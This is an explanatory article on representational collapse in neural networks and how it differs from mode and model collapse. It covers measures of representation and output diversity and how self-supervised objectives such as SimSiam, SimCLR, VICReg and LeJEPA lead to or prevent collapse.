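# Training diversity and rigid objectives as causes of representational collapse in machine-learning models

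## What is representational collapse, and how does it differ from mode collapse and model collapse?

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called representations, before it produces an answer. Representational collapse occurs when different inputs get nearly the same lists. In the extreme case, every input gets one identical list. Researchers have proposed several causes, including training data with too little variety, training goals that reward only one kind of answer, and training that ignores or discards unusual examples. The evidence is easy to misread because two other problems have similar names. Mode collapse is a loss of variety in what a model produces, and model collapse is the decay of a series of models, each trained on the output of the last.

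### Representations, features and objectives

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals into ten species. Each photograph enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's output. This vector is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write the last layer's vector as h(x), where x is the photograph. A linear classifier then computes one score per species, Wh(x) + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of offsets, and the label is the species with the highest score. Because the classifier uses only h(x), any information about the photograph that is missing from h(x) cannot affect the label.

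A feature is a property of the input that a representation makes available, for instance as a direction in the space of h(x). If vectors shift steadily along one direction as the animals' ears get longer, then ear length is a feature, whether or not the label depends on it. (Papyan and colleagues instead call the whole vector h(x) the "last-layer features".) Researchers usually check for a feature with a linear probe. They freeze the network, train a new linear classifier on its representations to predict, say, long ears or short, and measure the classifier's accuracy.

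The training distribution is the source of the training photographs, including how common each species is, which cameras took the pictures, and in what weather. The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve. For a classifier, it is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct species, averaged over the photographs. This loss has no terms for ear length, season or posture. A photograph of a fox has a loss of about 0.11 if the network gives "fox" a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gives 0.5.

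Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, includes 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are automatic cameras for monitoring wildlife. It treats the data as a mixture of domains, here one per camera, and a shift as a change in their proportions. The later photographs may come from cameras absent from training, or from the same cameras in different proportions. Photographs drawn from the training mixture are called in-distribution, and those from a different mixture are called out-of-distribution.

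How a shift affects accuracy depends on the features the classifier uses. Suppose most badgers in the training set stood in front of trees. A network that relies on the trees will do well on new photographs from the same cameras but badly on those from a camera in a meadow, unless it also has a feature for the striped face and gives it enough weight. Not every shift does harm. Koh and colleagues chose shifts that lower accuracy and set aside datasets on which the drop was not appreciable. But the badger example explains much of the interest in collapse, since a model may lose a distinction without lowering its accuracy on the training distribution, and then need that distinction after a shift.

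### What collapses

| Term | What collapses | Natural point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Representational collapse | Distinctions between a model's internal vectors | The same model earlier, or one with different training |
| Dimensional collapse | The number of directions in which those vectors vary | The number of dimensions available |
| Neural collapse | Differences between final-layer vectors within a class | Differences between classes |
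| Mode collapse | The variety of one generative model's outputs | The range of valid outputs |
| Model collapse | The fidelity of successive models, rare content first | The original data |

The clearest geometric definitions come from self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. A common method makes two distorted copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give both copies similar vectors. If that were the only goal, the network could meet it by giving every photograph the same vector, which would be useless. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) calls this complete collapse and distinguishes it from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors differ but span only part of the space. For example, if each vector has three numbers, the second always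 twice the first and the third always zero, then all the vectors lie on one line and the representation uses only one of its three available dimensions. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes dimensional collapse as redundancy between dimensions. To detect it, Jing and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of the vectors and look for singular values near zero, which correspond to directions in which the vectors barely vary. Effective rank summarises the singular values in a single number.

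Counting the directions in which representations vary does not show which distinctions have been lost. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) instead define representational collapse as the degradation, during fine-tuning, of representations that would have been useful for many tasks. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a specific task. They point out that the distance the vectors move does not measure this degradation, since adding the same constant to every vector moves them all and destroys nothing. The geometric and functional definitions can also disagree. A network might use many directions to represent camera noise, or represent everything a biologist wants in only a few.

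Neural collapse is a more specific pattern. It sets in late in the training of a classifier, after the network already labels essentially every training photograph correctly and training continues to push the loss towards zero. Papyan and colleagues describe four parts of it:

- The final-layer vectors of each class converge to the mean of that class.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length and as far apart in angle as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
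- The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The classifier's decision reduces to picking the class with the nearest mean.

For ten species, the end state is ten points, which span nine dimensions even if h(x) has 512. That is a drastic loss of dimensions, but Papyan and colleagues associate this collapse with better generalisation and robustness, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes it as often beneficial. Any damage is to distinctions that the labels leave out. In the limit, a fox cub and an adult fox in the training set get the same vector. The definition covers only the final layer, so earlier layers may still represent them differently.

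Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's outputs. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks, mode collapse happens when the generator maps several different random inputs to the same output. Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common, and the generator may then produce many images that share a colour scheme, or many views of the same dog. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies the term to language models that favour a narrow set of responses over the wider range of plausible ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, call the same thing output diversity collapse. Researchers judge an image generator against its training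 data, but usually judge a language model against an earlier version of itself. The term applies only where many outputs are valid, so a model whose outputs become less varied because it stops giving wrong answers to an arithmetic question has not undergone mode collapse.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a degenerative process across generations of generative models, in which the output of one generation contaminates the training data of the next. The models first lose the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare content. Later they converge on a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much less variance. For example, a series of animal-picture generators might first stop producing pangolins and eventually produce mostly dogs.

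The literature does not use the term "model collapse" consistently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. One of them, the disappearance or blurring of modes in the real data, overlaps with mode collapse. Others conflict with each other. If error on real data rises for a few generations and then levels off, the models have collapsed under a definition that counts any rise, but not under one that requires error to grow without bound.

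### Rich representations, repetitive outputs

A model's outputs can lose variety while its representations stay the same, so evidence about outputs can't replace evidence about representations. For example, suppose a caption writer attached to the animal network gives three valid captions for a photograph probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so repeated sampling produces a mixture of all three. If we multiply all the scores from which it computes these probabilities by 50 and change nothing else, the first caption's probability rises to about 0.999, and the model writes it almost every time. The representation of the photograph is exactly the same, so a probe for ear length or season would do as well as it did before.

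Representations can also collapse while the outputs stay varied. Suppose the network gives every photograph the same vector, and the caption writer still assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three captions. The captions sampled for any one photograph are as varied as they were at the start, but they no longer depend on the photograph. Measuring the variety of captions per photograph would therefore not detect the collapse, even though it is complete.

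In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) distinguishes encoding, which turns the input into an internal representation, from readout, which turns that representation into an answer. Training can alter either step.

### How a language model gets its training

Much of the evidence on outputs comes from language models, which are trained in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and four methods matter most.

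- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, which people or other models have written.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from human comparisons of outputs. Developers fit a reward model that predicts those preferences, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses but, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop.
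- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward when a program can confirm the result, such as a correct final answer in mathematics.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) says that, roughly, SFT teaches format and basic instruction following, preference methods mostly shape style, and RLVR improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. Developers can combine or skip stages. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models include two lines trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, and another that applies RLVR directly to the base model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

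Each new training stage usually changes both the data and the objective. If outputs become less varied after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the cause could be imitation itself or the particular responses the model imitated. Karouzos and colleagues criticize earlier work for blaming specific methods without separating their effects from those of the data.

### Three hypotheses

The claim that narrow training and rigid objectives cause collapse combines three hypotheses, any of which could be true without the others. Testing one requires changing a single factor while holding the rest fixed. It also requires specifying in advance which kind of collapse should follow, because less varied captions would not confirm a prediction about internal vectors.

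The narrow-data hypothesis is that training data with little variety leaves a model with fewer features or fewer kinds of output. A fair test trains the same network separately on two sets of photographs, say 50,000 from five cameras and 50,000 from three hundred, with the same objective, the same number of steps, and the species in equal proportions. The hypothesis gains support if probes recover fewer properties from the five-camera network. It is weakened if the two networks do equally well, or if a gap seen in looser comparisons closes once the number of photographs is equal. Both networks must also be tested on the same photographs, because pictures from five cameras vary less and their representations would probably vary less even in a healthy network.

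An objective is **rigid** if it gives no credit for distinctions or answers beyond those it scores. A loss that scores only whether a photograph shows a fox gives no credit for telling a badger from an otter. A reward for a correct final answer is the same whether a model always uses one method or uses ten. Rigidity is a matter of degree, since every objective leaves something unscored. It also differs from a penalty, because the fox loss does not penalize a network for keeping badgers and otters apart. The hypothesis is that models tend to lose what earns no credit. To test it, a researcher would keep the same photographs and network, change only what the objective scores, for instance from "fox or not" to all ten species, and then probe for properties that neither version scores, such as posture. Poorer probe results under the narrower objective would support the hypothesis. If probes recover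 posture equally well under both, lack of credit was not enough to remove it.

Training data and objectives are not always easy to separate. In RLHF, the reward model is trained on preference data, so a narrow set of human judgements produces a narrow objective.

**Suppressed signals.** Training may also remove rare or odd examples, or give them so little weight that they hardly affect the model. A filter that deletes blurred night-time photographs, for example, might delete most of the photographs of nocturnal species. This overlaps with narrow data, but the more specific prediction is that the damage should depend on which examples are removed. One test compares a filter that removes unusual photographs with one that removes the same number at random. If training keeps rare examples but gives them little weight, the test compares different weights on identical data. The hypothesis gains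 support if the model loses more distinctions among rare animals under the targeted filter than under the random one. It loses support if random deletion does as much damage, or if the targeted filter improves the model because most of the odd photographs were mislabelled.

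## How is diversity in representations and outputs measured?

Testing any of the three hypotheses requires measuring how varied a model's representations or outputs are. Researchers use several measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. They compute representation diversity from a network's activations and output diversity from the finished text or images, often after a separate model has turned the text or images into vectors.

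### Counting the directions in use

When the animal network processes N photographs, the d activations that one layer computes for each photograph form a table with N rows and d columns. Subtracting each column's mean gives a table Z. The covariance matrix ZᵀZ/N has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each activation, and its other entries show how strongly two activations vary together. Its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_d, are the variances along d perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along any other. If the photographs' activation vectors all lie on one line, only one eigenvalue is above zero.

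Counting the eigenvalues above zero gives the ordinary rank, which is a poor measure in practice because rounding error alone can make every eigenvalue slightly positive. Researchers therefore prefer softer counts. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in signal processing in 2007, divides each eigenvalue by their total to get shares pᵢ, then takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

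effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The participation ratio skips the logarithms:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

For four eigenvalues of (4, 4, 4, 4), the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 4. If the eigenvalues are instead (13, 1, 1, 1), the total is still 16, but the shares are 0.8125 and three times 0.0625. The entropy is then about 0.69, and the effective rank is about 1.99. The participation ratio is 256/172, or about 1.49, which is lower because squaring gives the largest eigenvalue more weight. The ordinary rank is still 4. The effective rank is the exponential of the order-1 Rényi entropy, and the participation ratio is the exponential of the order-2 Rényi entropy. Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues (2026) use Rényi entropies to track collapse in translation models in *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion*.

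Published effective ranks are not always comparable. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applies the entropy formula to the singular values of the table of vectors. For centred vectors, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the (13, 1, 1, 1) example would score about 3.28 instead of 1.99.

### What moves the count besides collapse

Effective rank depends on both the model and the inputs, so researchers should compare two networks on the same inputs. The order of models may stay the same on different inputs even when their effective ranks change. Garrido and colleagues found that models with higher rank on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also had higher rank on other image datasets. The relation was weaker for a set of car photographs that overlaps little with ImageNet.

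The number of inputs matters too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low when inputs are few. When the researcher can read every neuron, as in an artificial network, their approximation reduces to

1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(true value)

A true value of 50 would be estimated at about 33 from 100 inputs and about 48 from 1,000. Someone who tested one model on 100 photographs and another on 1,000 could mistake that gap for collapse. Chun and colleagues derived a corrected estimator and tested it on the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low, but it still showed the same overall pattern across layers, rising towards the middle of the network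 and then falling.

Noise, by contrast, inflates these measures. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and only one carries information, with a variance of 100. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to every dimension raises the participation ratio from 1 to about 35 and the effective rank from 1 to about 286, although the representation still carries only one feature. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this bias in estimates that average a token's vectors over a limited number of contexts. It also reports that the noise differs between models, by a factor of 700 across its own training runs. It addresses the bias by splitting the contexts into two halves and using only the variation that the halves share.

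A low dimension count, even if accurate, is not necessarily a problem. Garrido and colleagues compared 110 self-supervised image models and concluded that high rank is necessary for good accuracy on later tasks but does not guarantee it. On the car photographs, the best model from one training method was not the one with the highest rank. They advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same method. Chun and colleagues point to earlier work on image networks and the visual cortex in which dimensionality falls from stage to stage while categories become easier to separate. Neural collapse is an extreme case, in which the representations of ten species occupy only nine dimensions. A fall in effective rank is therefore a reason to use another kind of test to check whether the model has lost distinctions.

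### Cosine similarity, probes and CKA

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Averaging it over many pairs of inputs is a quick check for complete collapse, which makes the average 1. But the average can also be close to 1 without any collapse. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, and adding 10 to every coordinate raises it to 0.995 but leaves the vectors as far apart as before. The average can also be near 0 when the collapse is severe, as when half the vectors equal v and the other half equal −v, so that they all lie on one line.

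Shifts of this kind occur in real language models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four models, including BERT and GPT-2, with 768 activations per layer. In two layers of one model, XLNet, a single activation produced over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. When the researchers set activations to zero one at a time, those that dominated cosine similarity did not have a dominant effect on the model's predictions. Standardising each activation, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, corrected the problem. High cosine similarity without that step is therefore weak evidence of collapse.

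Diversity measured at one layer of a model may not reflect diversity at another. Tokarchuk and colleagues added a training term that spreads out a translation model's output-word embeddings. The embeddings became more varied and translation improved, but the vectors at the decoder's output became less varied.

Linear probes test whether a representation preserves a particular distinction, which the geometric measures don't show. A probe that predicts ear length with 90% accuracy may have learned the task by itself, so its accuracy alone doesn't establish that the network represents ear length. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels that it can only memorise. A large gap between accuracy on the real task and on this control is evidence that the probe's accuracy reflects the representation.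 Belinkov (2021) reports in the survey *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to show a larger gap than nonlinear ones.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. For example, if long-eared animals are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and short-eared ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates the two groups, yet the vectors determine ear length exactly. Probes also cover only the properties that researchers think to test.

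Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of representations, for instance those of one network before and after fine-tuning. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from the idea that two representations are alike if they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. For centred tables X and Y, computed from the same inputs, linear CKA is

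CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if someone rotates all the vectors or rescales them by one factor.

CKA can show that a representation has changed, but not whether it lost or gained directions. Deleting three of the four directions from the representation with eigenvalues (4, 4, 4, 4) gives a CKA of 0.5 between the old and new versions. Gaining those three directions would also give 0.5, because the formula is symmetric. With eigenvalues (13, 1, 1, 1), deleting the three small directions leaves CKA at about 0.99, even if those directions held all of the network's information about posture.

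The score also has sampling problems. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the standard version tends towards 1, even for unrelated random matrices, when there are many more activations than inputs, and recommends a debiased version. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower the score for otherwise identical representations. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most variants of the score needed about 10,000 images to stabilize.

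### Counting distinct outputs

A researcher can measure the variety of a caption writer's output by sampling many captions, converting each to a vector with a separate embedding model, and averaging the distances between pairs. This mean pairwise distance is the most common measure of this type, but it levels off quickly as the number of kinds of caption grows. If captions fall into m equally common and completely different kinds, two captions drawn at random differ in kind with probability 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

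*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes measuring diversity as an effective number of distinct outputs. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, and fills an n × n matrix K with the similarities between all pairs of n outputs. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are here the eigenvalues of K/n. Ten identical captions score 1, ten completely different ones score 10, and nine copies of one caption plus a completely different one score about 1.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula to other orders, which weight rare items differently. The nine-and-one sample scores 2 at order 0, which counts the kinds, and about 1.22 at order 2. Low orders are therefore better for detecting the loss of rare content.

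The Vendi score is the effective rank of a similarity matrix. In the caption example, the vectors come from the model used to embed the captions, so a low score is evidence about the caption writer's outputs, not its internal representations.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on collections of 10,000 items. They varied the number of categories, how evenly items were split between them, or how far apart the categories were, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. They advise against using mean pairwise distance, which did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score. Changing the embedding model changed some results, and no measure responded to only one of the three kinds of variation. Their text came from Wikipedia, so the ranking of measures may not hold exactly for model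 output.

None of these measures accounts for output quality. A captioning model that produced different nonsense each time would get a high Vendi score, and training that stopped the nonsense would look like mode collapse. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend pairing their score with a measure of quality. Another option is to discard invalid outputs and measure the diversity of the rest.

### Counting solved problems

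For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k measures only correctness. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 0.5, because extra attempts don't help. Model B solves every problem with probability 0.2 per attempt, so its pass@1 is 0.2 and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.97. Model B overtakes model A at k = 4. A developer should therefore prefer A when allowing one attempt, but B when able to check sixteen.

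*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) gives the standard way to estimate pass@k. The method takes at least k independent samples and computes the chance that a random subset of size k contains at least one correct answer. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, 56 of the 252 possible subsets of size 5 contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is about 0.78. Substituting the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is too low on average.

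A model can achieve a high pass@k even if it uses the same method every time it succeeds. A fall in pass@k also doesn't show what the model lost, which may be a useful method or only some lucky guesses.

### Similar meaning, different form

Much of the concern about language models is that different models give similar answers, which researchers call homogeneity. Mode collapse concerns the variety within one model. For example, two models could each repeat a single poem, but the two poems could be completely different. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured similarity within and between models using 25 metrics, which covered features such as meaning, grammar and the use of headers. After filtering out irrelevant and incomplete responses, they had at least 30 from each of 18 models for each of 279 open-ended prompts.

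For each metric, they compared the average distance between responses from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs drawn across all prompts and models. Their normalised similarity is

N = (random − between models) / (random − within a model)

The score is 1 if two models' responses to the same prompt differ no more than one model's own responses to it do, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs of responses.

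| Property | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the whole response (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Overlap of word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

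The models' responses largely shared meaning but differed in wording, layout and how they opened and closed. Embedding similarity, the usual basis for claims of homogeneity, gave the highest N of all 25 metrics. When eight annotators rated 90 pairs of responses, embedding similarity correlated only moderately with their ratings of shared meaning (0.417, against 0.606 for sentence-by-sentence matching). Its correlation with their ratings of shared form was 0.140, which was not statistically significant.

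Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Individual models became more repetitive, with within-model distance falling in 17 of the 22 cases where it changed significantly. Distance between models rose in 14 of the 21 cases with significant changes. Embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% while sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%, so whether the models seem to be converging, even in meaning, depends on the metric. The cause of these trends is unclear because model size and architecture changed along with the training.

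## When does a training objective reward a model for discarding information?

The rigid-objective hypothesis concerns distinctions that earn no credit. Self-supervised learning provides a more extreme case, because some of its objectives improve when a network discards information. Suppose training minimises only the average squared distance between the vectors z and z′ of a photograph's two distorted copies, or views:

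‖z − z′‖²

A completely collapsed network, which maps every image to the same vector, has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. A network that maps both views of a fox to one point and both views of a badger to another also has a loss of zero, so the objective does not favour this useful network over the collapsed one. Any network whose vectors still depend on the cropping or recolouring can lower its loss by removing that dependence or by shrinking all its vectors towards zero.

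The constant solution exists because the network produces both sides of the comparison. With fixed labels it would fail. A classifier that gave every photograph the same output could do no better than a probability of 0.1 for each of ten equally common species, which is a cross-entropy loss of about 2.30. (Fixed labels do not prevent neural collapse, which merges examples within a class.)

Training found the constant solution in an experiment with SimSiam, a method introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020). SimSiam maximises the cosine similarity between views of the same image, so its lowest possible loss is −1. It normally includes a stop-gradient, which blocks gradients through one side of the comparison. When Chen and He removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached −1 and the outputs stopped varying between images. A linear probe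 then scored 0.1% on ImageNet's thousand classes, which is chance, compared with 67.7% when the stop-gradient was included.

### Negative examples and the dimensions they leave unused

Contrastive learning removes the constant solution by also comparing different photographs, called negative examples. Jing and colleagues analyse a common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, in this form:

L = −Σᵢ ln [ exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) / (exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2)) ]

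If all the vectors are equal, every exponential is 1 and the fraction is 1/N for a batch of N photographs, so the loss per photograph is ln N, or about 5.5 for a batch of 256. The loss approaches zero only if the vectors for views of the same photograph stay close together while those for different photographs move apart. The drawback is that these methods need many negatives, and therefore large batches or a stored bank of earlier examples.

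A contrastive objective can push the vectors for different photographs apart without using every available direction. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on ImageNet and examined its 128-dimensional output vectors. Some singular values of the vectors' covariance matrix were nearly zero, which means the vectors barely varied in the corresponding directions. The negative examples had prevented complete collapse but not this dimensional collapse. Jing and colleagues found two mechanisms that cause it.

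The first is augmentation, the random distortion that creates the views, when it is stronger than the data's own variation. They consider a network with one linear layer, z = Wx, and treat augmentation as noise added to x. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at the rate

dW/dt = WX, where X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

Here Σ₀ is a weighted covariance of the differences between photographs, and Σ₁ is a weighted covariance of the differences between views of the same photograph. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0)exp(Xt), so the weights along a direction in which X has eigenvalue μ are multiplied by exp(μt).

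Suppose one direction is coat colour, which has a variance of 1 between photographs, and recolouring adds a variance of 3. Then μ is 1 − 3 = −2, and by t = 3 the weights have shrunk to about 0.25% of their initial size. If body shape also has a variance of 1 but distortion adds only 0.5, μ is 0.5 and the weights grow to about 4.5 times their initial size over the same period. The objective rewards discarding coat colour because weight on it separates matching views more than it separates different animals. Jing and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 16-dimensional inputs and noise in eight of the dimensions, where strong noise made singular values of W vanish.

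The second mechanism operates even when augmentation is mild and μ is positive in every direction. It requires at least two layers, z = W₂W₁x. Jing and colleagues show that during training the two matrices line up, so that each direction passes through one singular value of each matrix, σ₁ and σ₂. These grow as

dσ₁/dt = μσ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = μσ₂σ₁²

If the two singular values are equal, the rate is μσ³, and a direction that starts weak grows disproportionately slowly. With μ fixed at 1, a singular value of 0.5 reaches 1 at t = 1.5, while one of 0.1 reaches only 0.102. Their ratio rises from 5 to almost 10, whereas in a single layer both would grow by the same factor and the ratio would stay at 5. The loss would fall if the weak direction grew, so the objective does not reward removing it, and the lag comes from gradient descent on stacked layers.

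Both derivations assume linear networks, and Jing and colleagues note that in nonlinear ones, what counts as "strong" augmentation depends on more complicated properties of the data and the network. The degree of collapse also depends on the layer. Most of these methods compute the loss after a small extra network, the projector, which developers discard after training. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, methods show varying degrees of collapse after the projector but not before it. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projector, collapse occurred in the representation that users keep, and ImageNet accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear projector. Their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector protects the layer before it from collapse.

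### Why stop-gradient works without negatives

SimSiam has no negative examples. It passes one view's vector z₁ through a small predictor network to get p₁, and compares p₁ with the other view's vector z₂. With D as the negative cosine similarity, its loss is

L = ½D(p₁, sg(z₂)) + ½D(p₂, sg(z₁))

where sg marks the stop-gradient. The computer uses the value of z₂ in the first term but treats it as a constant when working out how to change the weights. Training therefore moves the prediction towards the target without also moving the target towards the prediction.

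With stop-gradient, the constant solution still has the lowest possible loss, −1, but training takes a different path. A proof that the objective has a collapsed optimum therefore does not establish that training will reach it. Chen and He again observed collapse when they removed the predictor. Without it, the two halves of the loss together produce an update in the same direction as training without stop-gradient, at half the size. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales activations using each batch's statistics, cut accuracy to 34.6% in their test but did not cause collapse.

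Chen and He suggest that SimSiam in effect alternates between estimating a target for each image and fitting the network to those targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers another explanation, in which part of the gradient counteracts the component that all the vectors share. The two accounts are compatible, but neither provides a guarantee like that of an objective that gives collapsed vectors a worse score.

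### Penalising collapse directly

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, add such a penalty. For two batches of vectors, Z and Z′, their loss is

L = 25 s(Z, Z′) + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

The invariance term s is the mean squared distance between matching views. The other two apply to each batch separately. With d dimensions and n photographs, they are

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + 0.0001))

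c(Z) = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where zⱼ is the j-th coordinate across the batch and C is the covariance matrix, computed with n − 1 in the denominator.

The variance term v is positive whenever a coordinate's standard deviation is below about 1. For a constant output, s and c are both zero, but v is 0.99 for each batch, so the total loss is 49.5. Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation rather than the variance because the gradient of the variance approaches zero as the vectors converge, so a penalty on the variance would stop working near collapse.

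The variance term alone would allow every coordinate to be a copy of the first, but the covariance term c prevents this. If all d coordinates are identical with variance 1, every off-diagonal entry of C is 1 and c equals d − 1, which is 8,191 for the paper's vector size of 8,192. With these penalties, the method needs no negatives, stop-gradient or predictor. It reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, close to the best comparable methods of the time.

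A distribution can have the correct variances and covariances and still have an odd shape. For example, points in two dimensions can form an X, with each coordinate normally distributed and the two uncorrelated. Both VICReg penalties are then zero, although the points occupy only two lines. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses this example to argue for matching the whole distribution. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a family of methods that predict the representation of one view or part of an input from another.

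One proposed target for a model's representations is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction. For a fixed total variance, equal variances provably minimise the uncertainty in the weights of an unregularised linear probe. That uncertainty is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix. For eigenvalues of (4, 4, 4, 4) the sum is 1, and for (13, 1, 1, 1) it is about 3.08. A further result singles out the Gaussian shape for two kinds of nonlinear probe. These arguments concern unknown future tasks, and a developer who knew that only one direction mattered would have no reason to give the others equal variance.

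Comparing distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so their regulariser, SIGReg, projects the vectors onto random directions. For each direction a, it computes the characteristic function of the projected values, φₐ(t), which is the average of exp(it a·z) over the batch and determines their distribution completely. It then measures the distance from the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution:

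SIGReg = average over a of N ∫ |φₐ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where w(t) is a weight that fades for large t. If all the vectors are identical, φₐ(t) has magnitude 1 for every t, while the target falls towards zero, so the penalty is large. The full loss is

L = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

The prediction loss is the mean squared distance from each view's vector to the average vector of the photograph's large crops. λ sets the relative weight of the two parts, and its recommended value is 0.05. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 architectures without a stop-gradient or predictor on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy with a linear probe.

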